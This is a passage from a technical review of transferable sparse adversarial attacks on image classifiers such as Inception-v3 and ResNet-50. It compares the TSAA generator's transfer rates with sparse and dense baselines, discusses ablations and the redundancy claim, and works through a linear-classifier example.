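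At their default settings, SparseFool and GreedyFool change far fewer pixels than TSAA. To make the densities similar, He and colleagues raised GreedyFool's κ and SparseFool's λ, which sets how far past the decision boundary SparseFool aims. They ran only the stage of GreedyFool that adds pixels, as Dong and colleagues had done in their transfer tests.

With ε = 255, the results were:

| Source model | Attack | Density | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
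| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | PGD₀ | 0.56% | 56.50% (source) | 21.95% | 23.60% | 9.69% |
| Inception-v3 | SparseFool, λ = 10 | 0.52% | 100% (source) | 11.76% | 24.50% | 6.96% |
| Inception-v3 | GreedyFool, κ = 15 | 0.67% | 100% (source) | 15.09% | 26.37% | 11.94% |
| Inception-v3 | TSAA | 0.46% | 61.24% (source) | 63.76% | 85.94% | 46.22% |
| ResNet-50 | PGD₀ | 0.60% | 20.54% | 75.74% (source) | 43.50% | 16.72% |
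| ResNet-50 | SparseFool, λ = 10 | 0.66% | 27.18% | 100% (source) | 35.40% | 13.56% |
| ResNet-50 | GreedyFool, κ = 15 | 0.75% | 29.12% | 100% (source) | 43.88% | 30.09% |
| ResNet-50 | TSAA | 0.59% | 25.90% | 79.04% (source) | 85.96% | 60.18% |

With Inception-v3 as the source, TSAA changed about 411 pixels per image and GreedyFool about 599, yet TSAA's transfer rates were three to four times as high. With ResNet-50 as the source, TSAA's rates were about twice as high on VGG-16 and DenseNet-161.

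TSAA failed to fool its source model, Inception-v3, on almost 39% of images, whereas GreedyFool never failed. TSAA's perturbations fooled ResNet-50 and VGG-16 more often than they fooled Inception-v3, the network its generator had trained against. VGG-16 may tolerate conspicuous noise less well than Inception-v3 does. In Modas and colleagues' control experiment, random extreme changes alone fooled VGG-16 on 18.2% of images, so noise may account for most of the 24% to 26% success rate of the other attacks when transferred from Inception-v3 to VGG-16. TSAA's 85.94% is too high for that explanation, although a control with random changes at the same density would make the comparison firmer.

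A tighter bound of ε = 10 makes each change faint, so every attack needs many more pixels:

| Source model | Attack | Density | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | PGD₀ | 14.54% | 97.89% (source) | 9.70% | 12.73% | 8.16% |
| Inception-v3 | SparseFool, λ = 10 | 12.56% | 100% (source) | 7.99% | 12.63% | 11.40% |
| Inception-v3 | GreedyFool, κ = 40 | 18.19% | 100% (source) | 10.67% | 11.24% | 6.67% |
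| Inception-v3 | TSAA | 14.47% | 87.72% (source) | 45.32% | 50.38% | 28.98% |
| ResNet-50 | PGD₀ | 9.96% | 11.38% | 99.54% (source) | 21.42% | 20.74% |
| ResNet-50 | SparseFool, λ = 15 | 9.72% | 11.87% | 100% (source) | 13.39% | 14.23% |
| ResNet-50 | GreedyFool, κ = 30 | 12.64% | 12.35% | 100% (source) | 17.09% | 20.89% |
| ResNet-50 | TSAA | 10.52% | 9.20% | 72.90% (source) | 39.48% | 51.18% |

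At this bound, with κ = 0 and Inception-v3 as the source, GreedyFool changed 0.55% of the pixels and fooled ResNet-50 on 0.94% of images. Raising κ to 40 increased the number of changed pixels 33-fold, but the transfer rate rose only to 10.67%. TSAA reached 45.32% while changing fewer pixels than GreedyFool did at κ = 40.

The margin does not explain the gap in any simple way either. GreedyFool with κ = 40 keeps adding pixels until the wrong class leads by 40 on the source model, whereas a larger lead does not reduce TSAA's loss once the wrong class is ahead. The generator probably pushes easy images further past the decision boundary than necessary, since it cannot stop separately for each image, but it also leaves many images correctly classified.

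All of these rates depend on an unusual set of test images. He and colleagues report that every classifier got more than 90% of the clean images right, but VGG-16 normally classifies only about 72% of ImageNet validation images correctly. Either they selected easier images or they counted an answer as right when the correct class was among the top five. GreedyFool at its default setting fooled VGG-16 on 0.58% of images, so the transfer rates apparently leave out images that the victim already misclassified.

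The three competing attacks were also built to succeed on the source model, and none includes the techniques used to make dense attacks transfer better, such as momentum. The comparison therefore shows only that TSAA transfers better than attacks that were not designed to transfer. How well a single-image sparse attack designed for transfer could do remains untested here.

Ming and colleagues report the same figures for all four attacks alongside those for their own attack, on the same 5,000 images. They evidently copied the numbers from the CVPR 2022 version of the paper, so their tables confirm what He and colleagues published but are not a second measurement. Song and Jung re-ran the comparison in 2026 and found a narrower gap with ResNet-50 as the source model and ε = 10. Mean transfer to five convolutional networks was 25.23% for TSAA and at most 20.27% for single-image attacks.

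Once its generator is trained, TSAA is also much faster than the other attacks at similar densities. It took 0.006 seconds per image, while they took between 5.8 and 85 seconds. These times exclude training, which is worthwhile only for an attacker with many images to perturb.

### Why ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 is an exception

TSAA transferred less well than the other attacks from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3. At ε = 255, its transfer rate was 25.90%, compared with 27.18% for SparseFool and 29.12% for GreedyFool. At ε = 10, its rate was two or three percentage points lower than those of all three competing attacks.

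He and colleagues suggest that image size may be the reason, because their generator trained on 224×224 images, which are smaller than those Inception-v3 takes. But Ming and colleagues also used 224×224 images to train their generator against ResNet-50, and it fooled Inception-v3 on 41.62% of images at the same density of 0.59%. It differs from TSAA mainly in steering the changes towards regions that matter to the classifier. Image size may still play a part, but the location of the changes evidently matters more than He and colleagues allowed for.

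According to Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024) in *Supplementary Materials for “Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack”*, TSAA's changes lay in regions relevant to the classification when the source model was Inception-v3, but clustered near the border of the image when it was ResNet-50. The two generators had the same design, so the source model still influenced where the changes fell, even after training on a million images.

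At ε = 10, the most common wrong label for TSAA's images was the same on the source network and all three victims. It was "spider web" when the source was Inception-v3 and "jigsaw puzzle" when the source was ResNet-50.

The generator has to handle a million photographs with one set of weights, so it can do well by adding much the same texture to most of them, if classifiers tend to mistake that texture for a spider web. The texture would transfer to other networks that have learned similar cues for spider webs. It would be less useful to an attacker who needs one particular label, and TSAA's targeted perturbations did transfer poorly, at rates of about 10% or less.

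### Removing parts of the method

He and colleagues tested the parts of TSAA by changing one at a time, with ε = 255 and Inception-v3 as the source:

| Version | Density | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.46% | 61.24% | 63.76% | 85.94% | 46.22% |
| Penalty on the whole perturbation, no mask | 82.88% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
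| No sparse loss | 100% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| No quantisation during training (p = 0) | 0.47% | 19.92% | 29.06% | 50.88% | 21.44% |
| Straight-through estimator | 3.26% | 39.30% | 50.06% | 71.36% | 38.16% |
| No quantisation loss | 0.93% | 53.04% | 51.94% | 75.98% | 40.92% |
| Generator trained on one image | 0.47% | 87.07% | 43.97% | 65.52% | 23.28% |

Without the mask decoder, the generator still changed 82.88% of the pixels, despite the ℓ1 penalty on the whole perturbation. This supports the argument for choosing which pixels to change separately from how much to change them. He and colleagues did not measure transfer for this version because it was not sparse.

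With p = 0, the generator was trained without the threshold. The density of its perturbations barely changed, but their success on the source model fell by two thirds. Transfer fell as well, probably because the threshold spoiled perturbations that had worked with fractional masks. Overfitting cannot be the cause, because an overfitted attack would still do well on the source model.

The straight-through estimator, a common alternative for training through a threshold, applies the threshold at every step but computes the gradient as if the threshold were absent. A generator trained this way changed seven times as many pixels as the full method but transferred less well to all four networks. Dropping the quantisation loss doubled the share of pixels changed and lowered transfer by 5 to 12 points. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that sparse attacks transfer badly simply because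 they change too few pixels.

### One image against a million

The version in the last row of the table tests the overfitting explanation most directly. For each test image, He and colleagues trained a separate generator of the same design from scratch, on that image alone. They call this setting "ad-hoc".

Compared with the full method, these generators did 26 points better on the source model and 20 to 23 points worse on the three victims. The source model, bound and architecture were the same, and the density was nearly the same, at 0.47% and 0.46%, so the number of pixels changed cannot explain the difference. This pattern is typical of overfitting to the source model, which is how He and colleagues interpret it.

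The experiment also shows that training on many images is only part of the reason why TSAA beats the earlier attacks. A generator trained on one image still transferred much better than GreedyFool, with fewer pixels:

| Victim model | GreedyFool, κ = 15 (0.67%) | Generator trained on one image (0.47%) | Generator trained on all images (0.46%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 15.09% | 43.97% | 63.76% |
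| VGG-16 | 26.37% | 65.52% | 85.94% |
| DenseNet-161 | 11.94% | 23.28% | 46.22% |

On ResNet-50, TSAA leads GreedyFool by 48.7 points, and the single-image generator accounts for 28.9 of them. It accounts for about two thirds of the lead on VGG-16 and one third on DenseNet-161. So a good part of the advantage, and most of it on two of the three victim models, does not depend on the number of training images.

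He and colleagues do not explain this part, but the architecture may be responsible. A convolutional decoder applies the same filters everywhere and works from a compact code, so it may produce repeated patterns more readily than isolated pixels. Such patterns may also affect other classifiers more. GreedyFool adds pixels by the size of their gradients and has no such tendency. It also avoids the 30% of pixels where changes are most visible, which may reduce its transfer somewhat. Running GreedyFool without that restriction, or limiting it to patterned changes, would help separate these causes.

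"Overfitting one model on one image" also combines two problems, overfitting to the model and overfitting to the image. The single-image test varies only the number of images, and both kinds of generator were trained against one network. Testing for overfitting to the model would require training a generator against several networks at once and checking whether transfer to a new one improved.

Results on Vision Transformers suggest that this kind of overfitting remains. Ming and colleagues tested TSAA's ε = 255 perturbations from Inception-v3 on four transformers. The perturbations fooled the transformers on 10.70% to 25.88% of images, compared with 46.22% to 85.94% for the three convolutional victim models. Transformers may be harder to fool with scattered noise in general, but the generator may also have learned patterns that mainly convolutional networks respond to.

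The number of pixels still matters. GreedyFool's transfer rates rose as it added pixels, and TSAA's did too when He and colleagues relaxed the sparse loss to compare TSAA with dense attacks. With Inception-v3 as the source, TSAA's lead over GreedyFool at a similar density was more than twice GreedyFool's gain from a higher κ and the extra pixels that came with it. With ResNet-50 as the source and ε = 255, that lead and gain were much closer in size. Raising κ from 0 to 15 increased the share of pixels GreedyFool changed from 0.22% to 0.75%, and its transfer rate to VGG-16 rose 35 points, from 8.88% to 43.88%. TSAA's lead on VGG-16 was 42 points. On Inception-v3, GreedyFool gained 27 points and ended up ahead of TSAA.

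## The sparse generator against dense attacks

To support the claim that dense perturbations contain redundant pixels, He and colleagues compared TSAA with two dense attacks that also use trained generators. They built all the perturbations on Inception-v3 with ε = 10.

### Two dense generators

*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) introduced GAP, an attack that trains a network to turn an image into a perturbation. Its generator is much like TSAA's, but without a mask. If the largest change in the perturbation exceeds ε, GAP scales the whole perturbation down until that change equals ε, then adds it to the image.

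GAP's training loss is −log H, where H is the cross-entropy. Minimising this loss increases H, which lowers the probability the classifier gives the correct class. For Inception-v3, Poursaeed and colleagues got their best results with a different loss, computed from the class scores like Carlini and Wagner's.

This training does not reward the generator for leaving pixels unchanged. Poursaeed and colleagues also trained universal perturbations, single patterns that work on most images, and noticed that under an ℓ∞ limit the generator changed each pixel by the maximum allowed. In a separate test, they trained a universal perturbation against two networks at once, which TSAA's experiments did not include. Training against VGG-19 as well as VGG-16 raised the fooling rate on ResNet-152 only from 52.2% to 54.1%, but this is a weak test because the two VGG networks are so similar.

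The second dense attack comes from *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, in which Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) changed both the loss and the training images. Their "relativistic" loss subtracts the classifier's scores for the clean image from its scores for the perturbed one, and computes the cross-entropy from the differences.

Suppose a classifier gives a clean image scores of 9, 7 and 2, with the correct class first, and the perturbation has lowered the 9 to 8.5. The classifier still gives the correct class a probability of 82%, so the cross-entropy loss has a gradient of only 0.18 on that class's score. The relativistic loss uses the changes in the scores, which are −0.5, 0 and 0, and has a gradient of 0.77. It therefore gives the generator a strong training signal even when the correct class still has a high probability.

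Naseer and colleagues trained versions of the generator on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 pages of comics or the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. The attack is called "cross-domain" because generators trained only on paintings or comics also fooled classifiers of photographs. The generator outputs a complete image, and the attack then limits each colour value to within ε of the original, so any larger change is reduced to exactly ε.

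### Transfer at different densities

He et al. varied TSAA's density by changing λ_s, the weight of the sparsity penalty. The last column of the table gives the mean over the three victim models.

| Attack | Density | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 | Mean transfer rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAP | 98.98% | 91.62% | 82.42% | 86.26% | 72.14% | 80.3% |
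| Cross-domain | 99.91% | 98.10% | 88.96% | 95.86% | 83.76% | 89.5% |
| TSAA | 39.26% | 99.06% | 86.84% | 90.54% | 76.82% | 84.7% |
| TSAA | 27.54% | 97.82% | 70.90% | 75.82% | 54.34% | 67.0% |
| TSAA | 14.47% | 87.72% | 45.32% | 50.38% | 28.98% | 41.6% |
| TSAA | 7.98% | 71.36% | 32.82% | 36.00% | 20.60% | 29.8% |

At 39.26% density, TSAA beat GAP by 4 to 5 points on every victim and trailed the cross-domain attack by 2 to 7. If He and colleagues used the same 5,000 images as in their other tests, the sampling error on these rates is about half a point, too small to explain the gaps. They report only one result for each setting, so variation between training runs might explain the gaps instead.

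TSAA does not match GAP at lower densities. At a density of 27.54%, its mean transfer rate was 13 points below GAP's. Linear interpolation between the two densest versions of TSAA gives an estimate of about 36%, or 32,500 pixels, for the density at which the two rates would be equal.

At 7.98%, TSAA may not have done much better on DenseNet-161 than random noise would. It reached 20.6% on that model and 32.8% on ResNet-50. Naseer and colleagues found that Gaussian noise with ε = 10 changed the label on 17.1% of images for DenseNet-121 and 18.1% for ResNet-50. That noise was dense, however, and was tested on different images. The classifiers got more than 90% of He and colleagues' clean images right, so noise would probably have fooled them less often on that set.

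Between the highest density and the next highest, TSAA's success on its source model fell only from 99.06% to 97.82%, while transfer fell by 15 to 22 points. The denser version changes about 10,500 more pixels per image. These extra pixels matter little on the source model but a great deal on the victim models, as in Khormali and colleagues' attack. The comparison is indirect, though, because each density comes from a separately trained generator.

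### From fewer pixels to redundant pixels

He and colleagues accept that the number of pixels changed affects transfer when the pixel budget is limited. But TSAA at 39.26% is competitive with the dense attacks, so they infer that some of the pixels dense attacks change are redundant for a successful attack. In their view, sparse examples are "a natural consequence of removing redundancy" and can transfer as well as dense ones.

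This argument contains two claims. The first is that some sparse perturbations transfer as well as dense ones, which the table supports if 39% counts as sparse and GAP is the standard of comparison. The second is that dense perturbations change more pixels than they need to, which the experiment did not test. He and colleagues trained TSAA separately and never restored a pixel of a GAP or cross-domain perturbation to its original value. TSAA may have learned changes that work well on 39% of the pixels, while GAP's changes may work only in combination, in which case removing some of them would weaken the attack.

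Other studies give some reason to expect redundancy in dense perturbations. Poursaeed and colleagues saw their generators converge on simple patterns that changed the prediction for most images. Nakka and Alahi (2025) found in *NAT* that two later dense generators produced nearly the same texture whatever the image. One of them, trained against a 512-channel layer of VGG-16, left about 83% of those channels largely unaffected. If a perturbation repeats one texture across the whole image, some of the repetitions may be unnecessary. Finding out how many would require removing some and testing the rest.

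The comparison also lacks an obvious control, the TSAA generator trained at ε = 10 without the sparsity penalty. He and colleagues trained a generator without the penalty only at ε = 255 and did not report its transfer rates. If the control at ε = 10 had a mean transfer rate of 85%, the extra pixels would add nothing for this generator. If it reached 95%, sparsity would lower the rate by about ten points, and TSAA would match GAP only because it is a better generator in other respects. The published results are compatible with either outcome.

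Differences in training can easily be large enough to matter here. Naseer and colleagues trained a generator on paintings against ResNet-152, once with each loss:

| Loss | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | SqueezeNet | DenseNet-121 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 79.21% | 78.96% | 69.32% | 66.45% |
| Relativistic cross-entropy | 86.95% | 85.88% | 77.81% | 75.21% |

The change of loss raised transfer by 7 to 9 points, more than either gap in mean transfer between TSAA and the dense attacks. The training images had a similar effect. With the relativistic loss and ResNet-152 as the source, the generator fooled VGG-16 on 87.0% of images after training on paintings and on 95.4% after training on ImageNet. TSAA was trained on ImageNet with Carlini and Wagner's loss, so it differs from the two dense attacks in more than density.

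GAP could also have performed better than it did in this experiment. It fooled Inception-v3 on 91.62% of He and colleagues' images, but Poursaeed and colleagues reported 98.3% at the same bound on the full ImageNet validation set. The selection of images may explain part of the difference, since images that a classifier gets right easily are harder to attack. The training loss could also explain part of it, if He and colleagues used cross-entropy instead of the loss that worked best on Inception-v3. TSAA's lead over GAP is under five points, so a better-trained GAP might have erased it.

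Even the ranking of the dense attacks depends on the set-up. Nakka and Alahi tested GAP and the cross-domain attack at ε = 10, with VGG-16 as the source and 16 convolutional networks as victims. GAP averaged 59.2% and the cross-domain attack 60.9%, a gap of 1.7 points, whereas He and colleagues found a gap of nine points.

### How large the perturbations are at the same bound

All the attacks in He and colleagues' table had the same per-pixel bound, but that does not make their perturbations equally large. A useful second measure is the root-mean-square (RMS) change, the square root of the average squared change over all colour values, including the unchanged ones. It equals the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. If an attack changes a share d of the values, none by more than ε, then

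RMS change ≤ ε · √d

For a dense attack at ε = 10 the limit is 10. At 39.26% density it is 10 × √0.3926, or about 6.3. The table compares these limits with those for TSAA's perturbations at ε = 255, assuming that all three colour values change in every changed pixel:

| Perturbation | Density | Largest possible change | Highest possible mean change | Highest possible RMS change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
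| Dense, ε = 10 | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| TSAA, ε = 10 | 39.26% | 10 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| TSAA, ε = 10 | 7.98% | 10 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| TSAA, ε = 255 | 0.46% | 255 | 1.2 | 17.3 |

The perturbation with the fewest pixels has the highest RMS limit, so it is not smaller in every sense. An attack reaches the limit of 17.3 only by switching values from 0 to 255 or the reverse. A mid-grey value can move by only about 128, so the limit would be 8.7 if all the changed pixels were mid-grey. The image and the changes TSAA makes therefore determine whether the 411 changed pixels produce a larger or smaller RMS change than a dense perturbation at ε = 10.

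At ε = 10, TSAA transferred better than GAP even though its RMS limit was 37% lower. A dense attack would need an ε of 6.3 to have the same RMS limit. Poursaeed and colleagues found that lowering ε from 10 to 7 reduced GAP's success on the source model by 13 to 16 points. The cross-domain generator trained on paintings lost only 2 to 4 points. These figures are not transfer rates, but they suggest that a comparison at equal RMS change would widen TSAA's lead over GAP and might narrow its deficit against the cross-domain attack.

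The same arithmetic makes the fall in TSAA's transfer at lower densities harder to interpret. As the density dropped from 39.26% to 7.98%, the RMS limit dropped from 6.3 to 2.8, so the perturbations were limited to both fewer pixels and less total change. An experimenter could separate the two effects by raising ε as the density falls. Matching the RMS limit of a dense attack at ε = 10 would require an ε of about 16 at 39.26% density, 26 at 14.47% and 35 at 7.98%. If transfer still fell as steeply, the number of pixels would be the likely cause.

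*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) avoids relying on a single bound by running each attack at values of ε from 2 to 32 and comparing how noticeable the perturbations are at matched success rates. A similar comparison for sparse attacks would vary the density and ε together. Song and Jung have since developed a way to steer a generator's density towards a chosen target, which would make this easier.

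### Dense transfer rates in 2025 and 2026

He and colleagues used dense baselines from 2017 and 2019, and stronger dense generators now exist. Nakka and Alahi's attack, NAT, trains each generator to disturb a single channel in a middle layer of VGG-16, whereas earlier generators targeted the whole layer. They trained 512 generators briefly, kept the 40 that transferred best to DenseNet-121, and trained those fully. In the test with 16 convolutional victims described above, the top-ranked generator averaged 84.0%, about 23 points more than the cross-domain attack. Using a second network to choose generators gave NAT an advantage that a strict one-source comparison would not allow, but Nakka and Alahi report that NAT still beat the earlier attacks when they used only the source model to choose.

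Attacks on single images have also improved. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, refined the iterated gradient-sign attack with momentum. Each of their attack's ten steps works as follows:

1. Pick a point near the current image by moving each colour value a random distance in the direction of the gradient from the previous sample, and compute the gradient there.
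2. Repeat this until there are 20 gradients, and average them.
3. Add the average to the momentum from earlier steps, and move every colour value by 1.6 in the resulting direction.

The aim is to find an image with high loss throughout its neighbourhood, because such an image is more likely to also fool a victim model with a slightly different loss surface. With ResNet-50 as the source, mean transfer to eight victims was 79.9% with guided sampling and 63.7% with purely random sampling.

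Niu and colleagues used ε = 16 and 1,000 images. Their results include these:

| Source model | Attack | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | Momentum only | 32.1% | 49.6% | 100% (source) | 13.0% |
| Inception-v3 | Gradient-guided sampling | 69.1% | 86.9% | 100% (source) | 27.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Momentum only | 99.8% (source) | 54.9% | 44.2% | 11.8% |
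| ResNet-50 | Gradient-guided sampling | 99.3% (source) | 95.9% | 89.6% | 60.2% |
| ViT-B | Gradient-guided sampling | 80.8% | 89.9% | 87.4% | 100% (source) |

The route from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 is the only one that also appears in He and colleagues' comparison with dense generators. On that route, gradient-guided sampling reached 69.1%, while TSAA reached 86.84% with a tighter bound and 39% of the pixels. The two results come from different test images and possibly different copies of ResNet-50. Still, TSAA's advantage probably comes from its use of a trained generator and has little to do with sparsity, since the dense cross-domain generator reached 88.96% on the same route. In Naseer and colleagues' tests from Inception-v3 to ResNet-152 at ε = 16, the cross-domain generator trained on paintings fooled the victim on 98.9% of images, compared with 59.2% for the best single-image attack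 they tried.

The larger bound makes the recent figures look better. Gaussian noise changed ResNet-50's label on 25.8% of Naseer and colleagues' images at ε = 16, compared with 18.1% at ε = 10. But the attacks' perturbations do not use the full bound. Distortion measurements in the supplement to *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* imply an RMS change of roughly 9 to 10, against a limit of 16. A colour value reaches the limit only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. ε alone is therefore not enough to compare dense attacks, even when their results are measured.

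Dense attacks also differ greatly from one another under identical conditions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them in a common set-up, normally with ResNet-50 as the source and ε = 16. The plain iterated gradient-sign attack fooled VGG-16 on 36.5% of images and Inception-v3 on 17.7%. GRA, which averages gradients from nearby images, reached 84.6% and 81.9%. Some published methods failed to beat established baselines here, and Wang and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons were not always fair. A sparse attack can therefore look better or worse than dense attacks depending on which ones it is compared with.

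The choice of victim matters just as much. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), P2FA, a recent dense attack built on ResNet-50 with ε = 16, fooled ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, on 41.0% of images, and the transformers Swin-B and ViT-B on 33.4% and 16.2%. That study uses a smaller bound for its main tests because large distortions can make transfer look stronger than it is. NAT also averaged only 25.0% on seven transformers. He and colleagues compared TSAA with the dense generators on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-161, all older convolutional networks like the source. They did not test whether a density of 39% would be enough to match a dense generator on newer networks.

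## A worked example with two linear classifiers

For two linear classifiers, we can calculate with simple arithmetic how restoring some pixels of a dense perturbation affects transfer. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result, and real networks differ from it in several ways.

Each classifier computes its margin as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Call the source model's weights wᵢ and the victim's vᵢ, with one value per pixel, as in a greyscale image. The gradient-sign attack moves each pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the source margin. The two margins then fall by

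source: D_S = ε · Σ |wᵢ|

victim: D_V = ε · Σ vᵢ · sign(wᵢ)

Every changed pixel lowers the source classifier's margin. It also lowers the victim's margin if the two classifiers' weights for that pixel have the same sign, and raises it if they have opposite signs.

### Ten pixels

Suppose the image has ten pixels and ε = 1:

| Pixel | Source weight | Victim weight | Fall in source margin | Fall in victim margin |
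| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 13 | 20 | 13 |
| 2 | −14 | 3 | 14 | −3 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | −9 | −6 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 6 | −6 | 2 | 6 | −2 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | −3 | −4 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 2 | −5 | 2 | −5 |
| 10 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| All ten | | | 80 | 40 |
| First four | | | 55 | 28 |

If the attacker keeps only the four pixels with the largest source weights, the source margin still falls by 55 out of 80 (69%) and the victim's by 28 out of 40 (70%). Four pixels picked at random would produce 40% of each full drop on average.

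Suppose the source model's margin was 50 before the attack. Both the dense and the four-pixel perturbation fool the source model, so the other six pixels are redundant there. The four-pixel perturbation lowers the victim's margin by 28. If that margin was 25 before the attack, the other six pixels are redundant on the victim too. If it was 35, only the dense perturbation fools the victim.

Removing pixels from the perturbation can even strengthen the attack on the victim. An attacker who knew the victim's weights would restore pixels 2, 6 and 9 to their original values, because changing them raises the victim's margin. The remaining seven changes would lower the margin by 50. An attacker with only the source weights couldn't tell which pixels to restore, since pixel 2 has the second largest source weight.

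### The share of the effect that remains

In a large image, the shares depend on how the weights are distributed. Suppose both sets of weights follow Gaussian distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations σ_w and σ_v, and the two weights of a pixel have a positive correlation ρ. The attacker keeps the fraction p of pixels whose source weights are largest in absolute value.

1. For Gaussian pairs, the victim weight is a multiple of the source weight plus independent noise that averages zero: vᵢ = ρ(σ_v/σ_w)wᵢ + noise.
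2. Multiplying by sign(wᵢ) gives the pixel's effect on the victim, which is ρ(σ_v/σ_w)|wᵢ| on average. This is a fixed fraction of |wᵢ|, its effect on the source. If the attacker selects pixels by source weight alone, both models therefore keep the same expected share of the fall.
3. Let t be the cut-off in standard deviations, so that the attacker keeps a pixel if |wᵢ| > tσ_w. The fraction kept is p = 2(1 − Φ(t)), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t.
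4. The share of the fall that remains is the integral of zφ(z) from t upwards, divided by the same integral from 0, where φ is the bell curve. The integral from t upwards equals φ(t), so the share is φ(t)/φ(0) = exp(−t²/2).

The table applies this to the four densities at which He and colleagues tested TSAA with ε = 10. The "overshoot needed" is 1 divided by the share that remains.

| Density p | Cut-off t | Share kept, largest weights | Overshoot needed | Share kept, random pixels | Overshoot needed |
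| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 39.26% | 0.855 | 69% | 1.44 | 39% | 2.5 |
| 27.54% | 1.091 | 55% | 1.81 | 28% | 3.6 |
| 14.47% | 1.459 | 35% | 2.90 | 14% | 6.9 |
| 7.98% | 1.752 | 22% | 4.64 | 8% | 12.5 |

The pixels restored first contribute little to the effect because they have the smallest weights. Restoring the weakest 10% of pixels removes less than 1% of the effect, and restoring the weakest half removes about 20%.

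### How far the dense attack must overshoot

The overshoot factor is the fall in the victim's margin under the dense perturbation, divided by the original margin. The dense perturbation fools the victim on an image if this factor is above 1. After the attacker restores the weaker pixels, the perturbation still works only if the factor was above exp(t²/2). This threshold is 1.44 at 39% density and about 2.9 at 14% density.

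The transfer rate depends on how many images meet this condition. Suppose the overshoot factor varies between images, with about two thirds of them within a factor of 1.5 of the median (a log-normal distribution). The example then gives these transfer rates for an easy victim, with a median factor of 3, and a harder one, with a median of 1.5:

| Density | Transfer rate, median overshoot 3 | Transfer rate, median overshoot 1.5 |
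| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 39.26% | 96% | 54% |
| 27.54% | 89% | 32% |
| 14.47% | 53% | 5% |
| 7.98% | 14% | 0% |

On the easy victim, the transfer rate barely changes until the density is well below 39%, then falls steeply as the threshold passes through the range where most images lie. On the harder victim, it falls from the start. A steady transfer rate therefore does not show that the removed pixels had no effect. The pixels removed at 39% density had supplied 31% of the fall in the margin, but the perturbation still fooled the easy victim on nearly as many images without them. TSAA shows a similar steep decline, but this is only weak evidence for the example because each density came from a different generator.

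An attacker can usually remove many more pixels before the perturbation stops fooling the source model than before it stops fooling the victim. Goodfellow and colleagues found that their one-step attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images with an average confidence of 97.6%, which suggests a large overshoot on the source. Suppose the source overshoots by a factor of 10, ρ is 0.3, and the two models have equally spread weights and equal margins. The victim then overshoots by a factor of 3. The source stays fooled down to a density of 3.2%, but the victim only down to 13.8%. If the attacker removes pixels until the source is barely fooled, as GreedyFool's dropping stage does, the remaining perturbation would produce only 30% of the fall needed to fool the victim.

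Raising ε can make up for changing fewer pixels. At 39.26% density, an ε of 14.4 lowers both margins as much as the dense attack does at ε = 10. The root-mean-square change is then 9.0, compared with 10 for the dense attack, because the dense attack changes weak pixels as much as strong ones. By this measure, moderate sparsity makes the perturbation more efficient. Strong sparsity makes it less efficient than the dense attack, since at 14.47% density ε would have to be 29 and the root-mean-square change would be 11.0.

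### Correlation and gradient alignment

The correlation ρ determines how far the transferred dense attack lowers the victim's margin, although it does not appear in the formula for the remaining share. In the Gaussian example, the drop is a fraction ρ of what the same attack could achieve with full access to the victim. Better agreement between the models therefore gives the attacker more overshoot, so more pixels can be left unperturbed without the attack failing.

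Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a similar result for other classifiers by treating the loss as linear near the image. They define gradient alignment as the cosine of the angle between the two models' loss gradients:

R = (g_S · g_V) / (‖g_S‖ ‖g_V‖)

Here g_S and g_V are the gradients of the source and the victim. R is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For an attack with a limit on its ℓ2 norm, R is the transferred attack's effect as a fraction of a direct attack's. With linear classifiers the gradients are proportional to the weights, so in a large image with Gaussian weights R is close to ρ. In the ten-pixel example R is 0.72, and the transferred gradient-sign attack has an effect of 40, compared with 60 for a direct attack on the victim.

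Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten eights and nines, using support vector machines, logistic regression, small neural networks and other classifiers. Attacks transferred significantly better between classifiers with better-aligned gradients. They measured transfer as the victim classifier's error under the transferred attack relative to its error under a direct one. The attacks limited the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation and changed almost every pixel.

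Their second test used sparse attacks, which altered up to 30 of 5,000 yes-or-no features of malicious Android apps so that classifiers would accept the apps as harmless. The main findings held except for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. These had been easy to fool on the digits but were much more robust here. Demontis and colleagues explain that a dense attack probably changes at least one feature on every path through a tree, whereas changes to a few features are unlikely to affect all the trees. A sparse perturbation can therefore miss the features that a particular victim uses, although the difference in data may also have contributed to the result.

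### Where the example breaks down

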